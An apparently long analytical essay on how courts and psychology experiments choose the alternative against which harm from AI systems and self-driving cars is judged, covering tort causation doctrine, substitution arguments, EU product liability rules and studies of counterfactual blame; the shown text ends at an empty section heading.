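To decide whether a defendant was negligent, a court needs to know "what particular precautions the defendant could have taken, but did not" (Mark Grady, 1989, quoted in Kamin and Rachlinski, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, 1995). Lawyers call such a measure an untaken precaution. The plaintiff usually names it, so the choice of baseline isn't left to the defendant, who has a motive to pick a flattering one.

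A plaintiff can be selective too. The law guards against this by requiring that the precaution would have prevented the injury and that it was reasonable to require it (Guttel, 2007, *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions*). American courts often explain reasonableness with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. Where a precaution only reduces the probability, the relevant P is the reduction. For example, a safeguard that cuts the yearly probability of a $100 million loss from 5% to 2% is worth $3 million a year. Under the formula, a developer that refuses to use it is negligent if it costs $2 million a year, but not if it costs $4 million.

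These requirements are in tension. A plaintiff who argues that the developer should never have released the model can easily show that this would have prevented her injury, but will struggle to show that it was reasonable to demand. If she argues instead that the developer should have added a one-line warning, nobody will object to the cost, but she must show that she would have read it. Robertson notes that a judge will probably dismiss a claim over a missing warning if the plaintiff admits he would have ignored one.

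Hindsight still gives plaintiffs an advantage. Kamin and Rachlinski asked 76 Stanford students to consider whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter, in case ice and debris caught under it and caused a flood. Some heard the evidence at a planning hearing, and others heard much the same evidence at a trial after a flood. Three-quarters of those at the hearing thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense, but most of those at the trial found the city negligent for having reached the same conclusion. Instructing the jurors to allow for hindsight and consider other outcomes made no significant difference. A court reviewing an AI accident can therefore overrate a precaution that the developer may have underrated.

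### Two fires

The but-for test fails in cases of overdetermination, where two causes were each enough to produce the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire that a railway had negligently started merged with a fire of unknown origin, and the combined fire destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so under the but-for test the railway did not cause the loss. If a second railway had started the other fire, both companies could have escaped liability in the same way. The Minnesota court held the railway liable for the whole loss because its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage.

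Defective products can raise the same problem. Robertson describes a policeman who died from two bullets that struck him a split second apart. One hit his chest, where his bulletproof vest should have stopped it, and the other hit his abdomen, below the vest. An expert testified that either wound would have killed him. The trial judge ruled for the manufacturer, reasoning that the policeman would have died anyway. The appeal court rejected that reasoning but still ruled for the manufacturer, on a different ground that Robertson finds implausible.

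In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright offered a more exact test, known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under NESS, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the result. In the railway case, one such set contains the railway's fire, the dry ground, the wind and the property in the fire's path. This set was enough to destroy the property without the other fire, but the rest of the set would not have been enough without the railway's fire. The railway's fire was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning, so was the other fire.

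The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential but non-binding summary of American law, reaches the same result in section 27. If several acts occur at the same time and each alone would have caused the harm, each counts as a factual cause. An official comment extends this rule to acts that were sufficient only in combination. Robertson tests the extension on a 1904 New York case in which 26 mills fouled a creek, each contributing a "merely nominal" amount of pollution. Suppose any 20 mills, but no fewer, were enough to ruin the creek. It would have been ruined even if any one mill had not polluted it, but each mill was a necessary member of a set of 20 that was sufficient, so all 26 are causes.

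Robertson thinks the extension goes too far. He imagines eight people who separately lean on a car at a mountain overlook until it rolls over the edge. Seven of them each supply 33% of the force needed, and Harriet supplies 1%. Since Harriet and any three of the others supply exactly 100%, she counts as a cause. She then escapes liability only through another rule, section 36 of the *Restatement*, which covers contributions that are trivial compared with the rest. Robertson would rather say that Harriet did no harm. As of 2009, he had found no court that used this reasoning about sets.

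An AI developer whose model adds slightly to a danger that many models create could resemble either Harriet or one of the mills. If a few other models create nearly all of the danger, the developer can argue that its own share is trivial. But if every developer's share is small, none is trivial compared with the others, and the *Restatement* gives them no excuse, even though each could truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero.

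### When a rival's product would have done the same

Suppose a woman asks two chatbots about her heart medicine, both wrongly tell her to double the dose, and she does. If either answer alone would have persuaded her, the case is like one in which two fires burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither company can excuse itself by arguing that the other's chatbot would have led her to double the dose anyway.

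In the usual plea, the woman asked only one chatbot, and its developer says that if it had refused to answer, she would have asked a rival's and received the same advice. Under NESS, the rival's chatbot is not a cause, because it never actually advised her. But that doesn't defeat the plea, which is about what would have happened after a refusal. Robertson's procedure corrects only the developer's conduct, so the rival's chatbot would still have been available. If the woman would probably have turned to it, the but-for test seems to relieve the developer of liability.

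Teng explains that under English law, a defendant cannot reduce its liability by arguing that another wrong would have caused the same damage. In *Baker v Willoughby*, a negligent driver injured a man's leg, and an armed robber later shot the same leg, which surgeons had to amputate. The driver still had to pay as if the robbery had not happened. The rule also covers wrongs that never took place. When Iraqi Airways wrongfully took over Kuwaiti aircraft, it could not rely on the argument that the Iraqi state would probably have kept them unlawfully anyway.

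Without this rule, the victim could lose her claim because there were two wrongdoers instead of one. The woman with the heart medicine cannot sue the rival, because it never advised her. If the rival's hypothetical negligence also excused the first developer, nobody would compensate her.

Courts do take innocent events into account. In *Jobling v Associated Dairies*, an employer negligently injured a worker who later developed an unrelated spinal cord disease that would have stopped him working anyway. The employer didn't have to compensate him for earnings lost after the disease set in. So the developer's plea may succeed if the woman would otherwise have found the same bad advice in a source whose publisher had done nothing wrong, but not if the rival would have been negligent too. This rule is in tension with the competitor clauses in safety frameworks, some of which let a company relax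 its protections when a rival's are weaker. The weaker the rival's protections, the more likely the rival is to be negligent, and the less an English court should allow the company to rely on them.

American law is less settled. In a 1928 Alabama case, a company rented out a car with no working brakes, and the driver hit someone without ever pressing the brake pedal. Neither working brakes nor pressing the pedal would have helped on its own. The court did not hold the rental company liable, and its reasoning would have excused the driver as well. William Prosser, a leading authority on torts, thought this badly wrong. He proposed that each wrongdoer should pay for having destroyed the victim's claim against the other, but Robertson reports that few courts have supported the idea.

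### Harm that was coming anyway

A defendant who caused an injury can still dispute how much the victim lost. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge in New Hampshire, grabbed an electric company's uninsulated wire and died from the shock. The court said that if he would otherwise have fallen to his death, the company owed nothing for the loss of his future, only for any suffering the shock caused. If the fall would have left him disabled, the company owed the value of the life he would have had with that disability.

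*Dillon* is hard to reconcile with the two-fires rule. Robertson illustrates this with a parachutist whose parachutes have all failed. Someone who negligently shoots him seconds before he lands may owe nothing, but someone who shoots him at the instant he hits the ground would seem to owe full damages under *Anderson*. Robertson accepts this tension but would reduce it by making the defendant prove how much of the harm was inevitable.

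The chatbot's developer could fairly make such an argument about the man with chest pain who read that he should rest. If hospital treatment would have given him only six more months of life, the developer took six months from him, not thirty years. But the developer would need evidence about this man's heart, not an average error rate.

### Someone else will supply the coal

Substitution is also a common argument for approving new coal mines. The argument is that if one mine doesn't supply the coal, another will, so approval makes no difference to the climate. These disputes are about whether to permit a future project, so they resemble safety cases more closely than compensation claims do.

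In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a federal appeals court considered four leases that would extend two very large mines in Wyoming. The bureau's environmental review assumed that if it refused the leases, other mines would replace all of the coal, leaving national emissions about the same. The court found no support for this assumption in the record and called it irrational, because removing a large supply of coal should raise the price and lead customers to burn less. The court ordered the bureau to redo the analysis but did not cancel the leases.

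The error was to assume perfect substitution. Suppose a mine would produce 100 tonnes, and that if the government refuses permission, other mines will produce 80 tonnes more and customers will burn 20 tonnes less. Approval then adds only 20 tonnes to the total, but under perfect substitution it would add none. A developer that says attackers would switch to another model makes the same assumption. Williams and colleagues list reasons to doubt it, such as that some attackers may not have heard of the other model or be able to run it.

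A court in New South Wales went further in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), when it refused permission for a new mine to supply coal for steelmaking. The company argued that steelmakers would otherwise get their coal elsewhere, with emissions at least as high. Chief Judge Brian Preston found that the company had not proved this. He added that an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because a hypothetical and uncertain alternative might have the same impact. This second point is about responsibility more than evidence, and is close to the English rule about other people's wrongs. But his reasoning leaves open what should happen when substitution is nearly certain.

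Other courts have been more receptive to the substitution argument. In 2016 Queensland's Court of Appeal upheld a decision that had accepted it for a large coal mine, on evidence that without the mine customers would burn just as much coal from elsewhere. In 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in environmental reviews, so a challenge like the one in Wyoming might be harder to win today. Courts have not agreed on a general rule that substitution is irrelevant, but the side that relies on it needs evidence of how buyers would respond.

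### Custom, better designs and the relevant risk

A company may also defend itself by comparing its precautions with those of the rest of its industry. Industry custom is evidence of what is reasonable, but it is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs sailed into a storm and lost the barges they were towing. Working radios would have brought them a weather warning in time to shelter. Most tugs had no such radios, but Judge Hand held the owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

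*Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel 2016) gives an economic reason for this. An industry may fail to adopt a worthwhile precaution even if all its firms and customers are rational, because no single firm gains enough to pay for finding out whether the precaution is worthwhile. AI developers that judge their safeguards by one another's could be in this position, particularly where new safeguards are expensive to test and rivals can copy the result.

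In product liability, many American courts require the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the danger. These courts then mainly compare the product with the same product plus an available safeguard. The requirement also protects manufacturers, because a design that would have prevented this injury but created equal or greater dangers elsewhere is not a reasonable alternative. The chatbot's developer could use this defence if its safeguard sent too many users back to web searches.

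Marchant and Bazzi's *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* discusses a crash in which the choice of comparison could have decided the case. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road in Arizona. Marchant and Bazzi think a human driver would probably have hit her too. But the car's laser sensor reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, which was enough time to stop, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking. The car may have done no worse than a human driver, but it did worse than the same car would have done with automatic braking enabled. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives, so no court had to choose between the comparisons. Marchant and Bazzi see a drawback in the stricter comparison, since it holds self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers and could delay cars that would save lives overall.

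A defendant may not be liable for an injury even if a precaution would have prevented it. Section 29 of the *Restatement* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Grady discusses *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), in which a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. At a lower speed, the car would not yet have reached the tree. But speeding does not make a falling tree more likely to hit a streetcar, so the collision was a coincidence, and the driver could still recover damages for his injuries. Similarly, suppose a chatbot lacks a safeguard that would have delayed its reply by ten seconds, and a user leaves home after reading the reply and is hit by a car. The delay would have prevented the accident, but preventing road accidents is not the reason to require the safeguard.

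### The European Union's new rules

Someone injured by software may be unable to show what a different design would have done, because the company holds the evidence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) addresses this problem. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants do not have to prove negligence, but they must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

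The directive eases this burden with presumptions, which the company may rebut:

- **Defect.** A court must presume one if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use.
- **Causation.** A court must presume it if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
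- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after the company has disclosed its evidence, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court must then presume whichever of them was too difficult to prove.

Courts still ask the but-for question, but the company now bears more of the burden of answering it. If a defect causes a chatbot to miss stroke symptoms, and a user with those symptoms stays at home and suffers brain damage, the court can presume that the defect caused the damage. The developer must then show that the user would have suffered the same damage without the defect.

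Other provisions limit the comparisons each side can use. The basic standard is the safety that people are entitled to expect, so claimants are not formally required to prove that a better design was possible, as American plaintiffs usually do, though such proof may help. A product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market or arrives later, so claimants cannot win just by pointing to the safest rival. A company cannot reduce its liability to the victim by showing that a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage.

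### Where the legal approach stops helping

Legal tests of causation differ between countries and are sometimes vague. According to a paper published by the Supreme Court of Western Australia, the "common sense approach" long popular with Australian judges is "not a test of causation at all". American verdicts can also depart from legal doctrine. In *The American Negligence Rule*, Grady (2019) finds that courts often allow juries to forgive careless conduct, such as a driver's failure to check a blind spot or a surgeon's failure to remove a sponge.

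Tort law also gives little credit for harm prevented elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that historians may judge a person's conduct over a lifetime, while the law focuses on the harmful outcomes of particular actions. A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients must still compensate the one she injures through negligence. This rule is sensible for deciding who pays but poor for deciding whether to license a self-driving taxi, because a regulator should count the crashes the taxi prevents.

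The greatest difficulty for AI is that a court cannot compare the defendant's conduct with lawful conduct until it knows what the law required. In negligence cases, the baseline depends on the defendant's duty, and few legal duties yet specify which safeguards an AI model needs. Courts may define some of these duties in lawsuits against companies such as Tesla and OpenAI. Under strict liability, which American law applies to some exceptionally dangerous activities, the defendant is liable even if it took every reasonable care. Grady explains that untaken precautions are then irrelevant, and that the causal question is whether the harm fell within the risk that brought the activity under strict liability. For example, if a machine is exceptionally dangerous because it throws out rocks, a business owner cannot use strict liability to claim for losses caused by its noise.

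Grady describes two old English cases that show how a developer's liability may depend on what it knew. In 1837 a farmer had to pay for his neighbour's cottages after his badly built hayrick caught fire, because the neighbour had warned him repeatedly and he had answered that "he would chance it". In 1856 a waterworks company escaped liability when its hydrants failed in an extraordinary frost and flooded a house. The system was new, and the company had no experience of how it would behave in such cold. A developer whose model fails in a way nobody anticipated can make the waterworks company's argument, but the argument becomes harder to make after the developer's own tests or another company's accident have revealed the danger.

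## Experiments on which alternatives people imagine

Courts have rules for choosing the alternative against which to judge someone's conduct, but everyone else, including the jurors who apply those rules, starts from whichever alternative comes to mind. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied which alternatives tend to come to mind, mostly with vignettes, which are short invented stories about an accident or other misfortune. They change one detail of the story for some participants and see whether the answers change.

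### Unusual and improper events

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story about Mr Jones, who is driving home when a drugged teenager runs a red light and kills him. In one version Mr Jones leaves work at his usual time but takes an unusual route, and in the other he takes his usual route but leaves early. People asked to complete a sentence beginning "If only" tended to undo whichever detail was unusual. Hardly anyone wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the junction a few seconds earlier, though this was true in both versions.

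Kahneman and Dale Miller turned such findings into a general account in *Norm Theory* (1986). They proposed that people judge an event against alternatives that the event itself brings to mind, as well as against their earlier expectations. People construct these alternatives from memory and imagination after the event. The more easily they can imagine a more ordinary version, the more abnormal the real one seems and the more strongly they react to it. People also find it easier to imagine a routine detail in place of an exceptional one than the reverse.

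The alternatives people imagine can affect how much money a victim receives. In *Counterfactual Thinking and Victim Compensation* (1986), Miller and Cathy McFarland asked people to recommend compensation for a man whom a robber had shot in a shop. Participants recommended over $100,000 more for the same injury if he rarely visited the shop than if it was his regular one.

An event can also be abnormal because it breaks a rule. In *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser described a university department where a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative staff are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both do so regularly. One day a professor and an administrator take the last two pens, and the receptionist can't write down an important message. Most people agreed that the professor had caused the problem and denied that the administrator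 had, though each had taken one pen. Psychologists therefore use "normality" for both how usual an event is and how proper it is.

These two kinds of normality can conflict when a developer leaves out a safeguard. If the developer has released every model without the safeguard, its absence is usual, and people may instead imagine changing something more unusual, such as the strange way the victim phrased his question. But if they know a rule requires the safeguard, its absence is improper, and they should notice it sooner. A published standard could therefore change how people see an accident even where no court would enforce it.

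Leaving a safeguard out is also an omission, and people often find it easier to imagine undoing an action than an omission. Kahneman and Tversky described two investors who each missed the same profit, one by switching shares and the other by deciding not to switch. Of their respondents, 92% thought the one who had switched would feel worse. But Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues found in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (2002) that this pattern can reverse after an earlier bad outcome. People expected a football coach who had lost one match, kept the same team and lost again to feel more regret than one who had changed the team and lost again. By the same reasoning, a developer's failure to add a safeguard should stand out more after a first accident than before it.

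Knobe and the legal scholar Scott Shapiro apply this research to law in *Proximate Cause Explained* (2021). Proximate cause is the legal limit on which harms a defendant must pay for. Many scholars regard it as a matter of policy rather than causation, because judges seem to decide it by asking what outcome would be good. Knobe and Shapiro reply that ordinary causal judgement already depends partly on what is proper, so judges who take wrongdoing into account can sincerely be judging causation. This would help explain why a bizarre act by a third party often seems to relieve the first wrongdoer of liability. The account describes how judges may be reasoning, and a lawyer who accepts it could still want them to reason differently.

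### Changing only the alternative

*Mental Simulation of Causality* (1989), by Gary Wells and Igor Gavanski, reports the early experiments most relevant to judging a developer's comparison. Wells and Gavanski kept the events the same and changed only what the alternative would have led to.

In one of their stories, a woman's boss orders dinner for both of them. Her dish contains wine, to which she is allergic, and she dies. The boss had considered ordering her a different dish, which contained no wine in one version of the story and wine in the other. Participants who read that the other dish had no wine saw the boss's choice as more of a cause of her death.

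In another story, a taxi driver refuses to take a disabled couple, who drive themselves instead and die because a bridge has collapsed. Depending on the version, the taxi either gets across safely or goes off the bridge as well. Participants saw the refusal as more of a cause of the deaths when the taxi got across.

Both answers make some sense. If the taxi would have gone into the river too, refusing the couple a ride made no difference to whether they reached the other side. The dinner story is less simple, because the boss was not limited to two dishes. He could have asked the woman what she could eat, which would have saved her in either version. When the story mentioned a second dish with wine in it, the boss's choice looked harmless, and participants may not have considered that he could have asked her.

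A developer can do the same thing without saying anything false. Suppose a company releases a model that gives dangerous medical advice and explains that the other version it considered releasing had the same fault. Judging by Wells and Gavanski's results, readers will probably see the decision as less responsible for the harm. The explanation is relevant to which of the two versions the company should have released, but it doesn't address whether the company could have fixed the fault or delayed the release.

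### A model of causal judgement

These experiments show that alternatives matter, but they don't predict how much. *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, by Quillien and Lucas, presents a mathematical model of how people single out one cause when an event has many. For example, a forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, but people say that the lightning caused it. The model covers cases in which people know all the relevant facts, so any disagreement is about which facts matter most.

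They explain it with a game. A player draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins only if both balls are coloured. The first box contains 1 green ball and 9 black ones, and the second contains 4 blue balls and 6 black ones. Alice draws green and blue, and wins. According to the model, someone who is asked whether the green ball caused her to win does the following:

1. Imagine the round again, many times over.
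2. In each imagined round, decide each draw separately. With probability *s*, keep what really happened. Otherwise, draw again at the true odds.
3. Work out whether Alice wins each imagined round.
4. Across all the rounds, measure how closely drawing green goes with winning.

The number *s* is called stability, and it sets how closely the imagined rounds resemble the real one. The chance that a draw has a given result in an imagined round is

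*s* × (1 if it really happened, 0 if not) + (1 − *s*) × (its true probability)

Quillien and Lucas found that a stability of 0.73 fitted their data best. At that value, Alice draws green in about 76% of imagined rounds (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1) and blue in about 84%. Winning then has a correlation of about 0.75 with drawing green and 0.58 with drawing blue. People should therefore see drawing green as more of a cause than drawing blue, even though Alice needed both balls to win.

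In simple cases like this one, the last step calculates an ordinary correlation. In general, it calculates the average effect that changing the cause would have on the outcome, adjusted for how much each varies. Quillien and Lucas suggest that people judge causes this way because it identifies causes that would also matter in other circumstances. Oxygen is present on many days without a fire, so knowing about it does little to help prevent the next fire.

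The same arithmetic applies to an accident. Suppose the medical chatbot's safeguard is off in 95% of consultations, one user in twenty badly misreads an answer, and a serious error happens only when both occur. By the but-for test, each is a cause. The model gives the misreading a score of 0.97 and the missing safeguard a score of 0.19, because the safeguard is off in nearly all of the imagined consultations anyway. The model therefore predicts that the less often a developer uses a safeguard, the less people will see its absence as a cause.

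Quillien and Lucas tested the model on games with more boxes. In their first experiment, a player drew from four boxes and needed three coloured balls to win. Two boxes had a 10% chance of giving a coloured ball, and two had a 90% chance. All four balls he drew were coloured, so no single draw was necessary and none passes the but-for test. Participants still rated the unlikely draws as more of a cause (6.45 on a nine-point scale) than the likely ones (5.35). A rival theory, in which people weigh how necessary and how sufficient a cause was, predicted the opposite. The final sample had only 37 people.

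The second experiment was larger and gives better evidence that what really happened affects which alternatives people imagine. The player needed two coloured balls from three boxes. One group saw him draw a coloured ball from all three boxes, and the other saw him draw a black one from the easiest. The average ratings were:

| Chance of a coloured ball | All three balls coloured | Black ball from the easiest box |
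|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.52 | 7.65 |
| 50% | 6.52 | 6.36 |
| 95% | 5.12 | – |

Both groups had practised the same game with the same odds, yet they disagreed about which draw mattered most. When all three balls were coloured, people imagined many rounds in which the hardest box gave a black ball and the easiest a coloured one, so the middle box decided the result. When the easiest box had really given a black ball, people tended to leave it black, so the player needed coloured balls from both other boxes and the hardest became the main obstacle. The model's predictions correlated with the five averages at 0.99, compared with 0.67 for the rival theory's. The correlation rests on only five averages, and Quillien and Lucas had chosen the value of *s* partly to fit them, but the reversal is hard to explain if people consider only general odds.

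When either of two events would have been enough to cause an outcome, however, people tend to pick the likelier one as the cause. Earlier experiments that Quillien and Lucas reanalysed found this, and the model predicts it too. So in an accident with two sufficient causes, like the merged fires that destroyed a house, people may blame the more routine cause more.

### Where the models fail

Boxes of coloured balls are much simpler than most accidents. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), Rehder, Zheng and colleagues used causes that only sometimes produce their effects and that can work through an intermediate step. They taught 47 New York University students that, in mice, hormone A usually produces hormone B, and either B or hormone C usually produces hormone D. Each student then made 56 judgements, some about mice in general and some about five particular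 mice. For example, they judged how likely a particular mouse would have been to have D if it had lacked C.

Rehder and his co-authors compared four models. One was the established account behind Quillien and Lucas's model, and another left out what had happened to the particular mouse. In the other two, which were new, people start from the real event and take a limited number of mental steps away from it. The established model fitted best for about 40% of the students and one of the new models for 29%, though the two had almost identical overall accuracy. The model that left out the real event fitted best for 21%, so about a fifth of the students hardly distinguished between what would have happened to this mouse and what happens to mice in general.

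The two best models predicted the average answers well, with a correlation of about 0.95. For individual students, the correlation fell to 0.73 for judgements about causes and 0.64 for judgements about what would otherwise have happened. The median stability was 0.26, so the typical student gave the real event much less weight than participants did in Quillien and Lucas's experiments, though the tasks differed and the figures may not be comparable. Some students stayed very close to the real event, while others ignored it. If safety reviewers vary this much, two of them could agree on all the facts of an accident but disagree about its cause.

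One of the errors matters for arguments about substitution. Some mice had C but not B, and the students had to say how likely D would have been without C. The models allowed for the chance that B would then have been present and produced D instead. The students seemed to assume that B would still have been absent, so their estimates were lower than the models'. This was only one experiment, with students reasoning about imaginary mice, but if people reason about chatbots in the same way, they will underestimate the chance that, had one chatbot refused to give someone bad advice, another would have given it. A developer who raises that possibility may then be correcting a real oversight.

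### How likely the alternative seems

An alternative can come to mind and still carry little weight. In *Counterfactual Potency* (2011), John Petrocelli and colleagues proposed a formula for how much an "if … then …" thought affects people:

potency = likelihood of the "if" × likelihood of the "then", given the "if"

Across four studies, the product of the two probabilities predicted how strongly a counterfactual thought affected people's judgements of regret, causation and responsibility. For the man with chest pain who read that he should rest, one such thought is "if the safeguard had been on, he would have gone to hospital". If someone thinks there was an 80% chance that the developer would have switched the safeguard on, and a 70% chance that the man would then have gone to hospital, the thought's potency is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the developer was known never to use safeguards, the first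 probability might be 10%, and the potency would fall to 0.07.

A court would ignore the first figure because the court assumes that the defendant acts lawfully in the imagined alternative. This seems right for deciding who is responsible, since otherwise a company could reduce its blame by being reliably careless. The first figure does matter for working out what would really have happened. A regulator estimating how many deaths a safeguard rule would prevent should account for the developers who would have used the safeguard without the rule.

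The formula is also a reason to doubt long chains of "would have" claims. A developer might say that if it had refused to answer, the user would have gone to a rival, the rival would have answered, and the answer would have been just as bad. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a chance of about 51%. People who hear the story as a whole may not multiply the probabilities.

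### Alternatives that excuse

Participants in the experiments so far had no stake in the answer, but developers usually do. *Inventing Racist Roads Not Taken* (Daniel Effron, Dale Miller and Benoît Monin, 2012) reports six experiments with white Americans on how people use the worse things they could have done. In the early experiments, some participants completed a task with an obviously racist option that nearly everyone would reject, and others completed a task without one. Those who could reject the racist option felt they had given more evidence of their own virtue. Afterwards they were less sensitive to racism and more willing to favour white people over Black people in decisions about jobs and money.

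The later experiments tested whether people invent opportunities to behave worse than they did. Effron and his colleagues made some participants worry that they might seem racist, then asked them about an earlier task. These participants remembered more opportunities to behave in a racist way than the others did. For example, they overestimated how many Black people they had seen. They seem to have distorted their memories so that they could imagine a worse alternative, which is called downward counterfactual thinking.

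These experiments suggest that a selective comparison needn't be a deliberate trick, though they were about personal morality and nobody has shown the same effect in companies. A safety team criticized for a weak safeguard may come to believe that its managers had seriously considered having none. A reviewer who hears "we could have released it without any of these tests" can reasonably ask for a document from the time showing that somebody proposed this.

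Critics' motives also affect which alternatives they imagine. Kai Epstude, Effron and Neal Roese (2022), in *Polarized Imagination*, ran four studies with 1,186 American Democrats and Republicans. Earlier research had found that people usually think about how things could have gone better, but in these studies the direction depended on politics. A leader's supporters were more inclined to think that events could have gone worse, and opponents that they could have gone better. Participants also blamed a leader more the closer the leader had come to causing a bad event, and this effect was larger among opponents.

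In an argument over an AI system, we would therefore expect its maker to mention the worse product it replaced and its critics to mention the safer product it could have been. A person's motive is a reason to check the alternative they mention, but it doesn't determine whether that alternative is the right one.

### Blame for automated vehicles

Experiments on automated vehicles have mostly found a bias against the developer. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied crashes in which an automated car was not at fault. Participants paid more attention to the blameless car if it was automated, and were more inclined to imagine how it might have avoided the crash, including with a human in control. They also held its maker more liable than the maker or driver of an ordinary car. Norm theory would predict this while such cars are rare, because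 the missing driver is the unusual detail.

People also seem to make less allowance for an automated vehicle's circumstances than for a human driver's. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that how much people blamed either kind of driver depended on how hard the situation was. But people blamed the automated vehicle more, even though some situations may be harder for a machine and others for a person. *Humans, machines, and double standards* reports a similar preference in dilemmas where someone is bound to be hurt, with participants judging the human driver's choice more permissible. It suggests that one reason may be that people find it easier to imagine being a driver with a split second to decide than to imagine being a machine.

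*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) argues that people's beliefs about what a machine can do also affect their judgments of blame and trust. In his essay *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), the surgeon Jonathan Slotkin attributes the demand for perfect machines to people's view of themselves. He points out that nearly all drivers believe they are above average, and says that they compare new technology with "an idealized version of ourselves". If he is right, a company can show that its cars are safer than the average driver and still fail to persuade people, because few of them think of the average driver as the alternative.

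The bias can reverse when a person and a machine share the driving. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described crashes that killed a pedestrian, in cars where either the human or the machine drove and the other could step in. If only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one, whether human or machine. If the one driving made a mistake and the other failed to correct it, participants blamed the machine less than the human. A fully automated car received an average blame rating of 76 for driving into the pedestrian. The machine's rating fell to 60 when a human was supposed to be supervising it, and to 49 when it was supervising a human. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so a lower opinion of the machine's ability doesn't explain the difference.

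The same team published this work in 2020 as *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, and related it to the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the Uber crash of 2018. After the Tesla crash, an unsupported rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film spread quickly. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* warns that juries might therefore be too lenient with the makers of partly automated cars. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people blame such drivers even when they could not reasonably have avoided the crash. Some of its 250 participants referred to the manufacturer's manual, which told drivers to stay alert. Most of the participants had rarely or never driven such a car, and their opinions may change with experience.

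Not every experiment fits this division. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) describes a study of semi-automated cars in which people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human driver. Blame probably depends heavily on who was supposed to do what and who made which mistake. A developer can therefore benefit from naming a human supervisor who failed to step in when it describes an accident, because people will tend to blame its system less, even if no human could have intervened in time.

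### Trial judges

Most of these participants were members of the public. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, put similar questions to 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, at training conferences in the United States and Canada. The judges read a story in which glare from a mirrored building causes a taxi to hit a pedestrian. Half read that a person was driving, and half read that the taxi drove itself. All read that self-driving and human-driven cars have similar accident rates.

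In the first study, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone, and 531 judges divided the fault between her and the taxi. On average, they assigned the taxi 52% of the fault when it drove itself and 43% when a person drove it. In these judges' states, a pedestrian who is more than half at fault recovers no damages. She would have recovered damages under 67% of the judges' decisions when the taxi drove itself, compared with 51% when a person drove it.

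The human driver's name also affected how much fault the judges assigned. In two of the states, the driver was called Brad, Bonnie or DeShawn, and the judges gave Brad 39% of the fault, Bonnie 47% and DeShawn 43%. Bonnie's share was not statistically distinguishable from the self-driving taxi's. People therefore don't have a single baseline for "a human driver".

In the second study, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and another 436 judges only had to set the damages for pain and suffering. The average award was $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one. A few very large awards pulled up both averages, and the median was $100,000 in each case. But only 6% of the judges awarded nothing against the self-driving taxi, compared with 13% against the human-driven one, and the difference in awards was still significant in an analysis that accounted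 for the skew. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, and many of those wrote that they had too little information.

In a summary on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Rachlinski and Wistrich say that people rightly expect more of a team of expert engineers than of an ordinary taxi driver, so the judges in the first study may have had good reason to assign more fault. They attribute the higher damages in the second study to "an intuitive animosity towards a new technology", because the injury was the same. The judges may also have been punishing the company for what they saw as greater fault, or guessing that a car with no driver had braked less and hit her harder.

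The first result also depends on the alternative used for comparison. A judge who compares the taxi with a human driver has no reason to assign it more fault, because a human would have been dazzled too. More fault could be justified if the judge compares it with the same taxi after better testing against glare. Rachlinski and Wistrich didn't ask the judges what they had imagined, so their results don't show which comparison the judges made.

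### Near misses and professional reviewers

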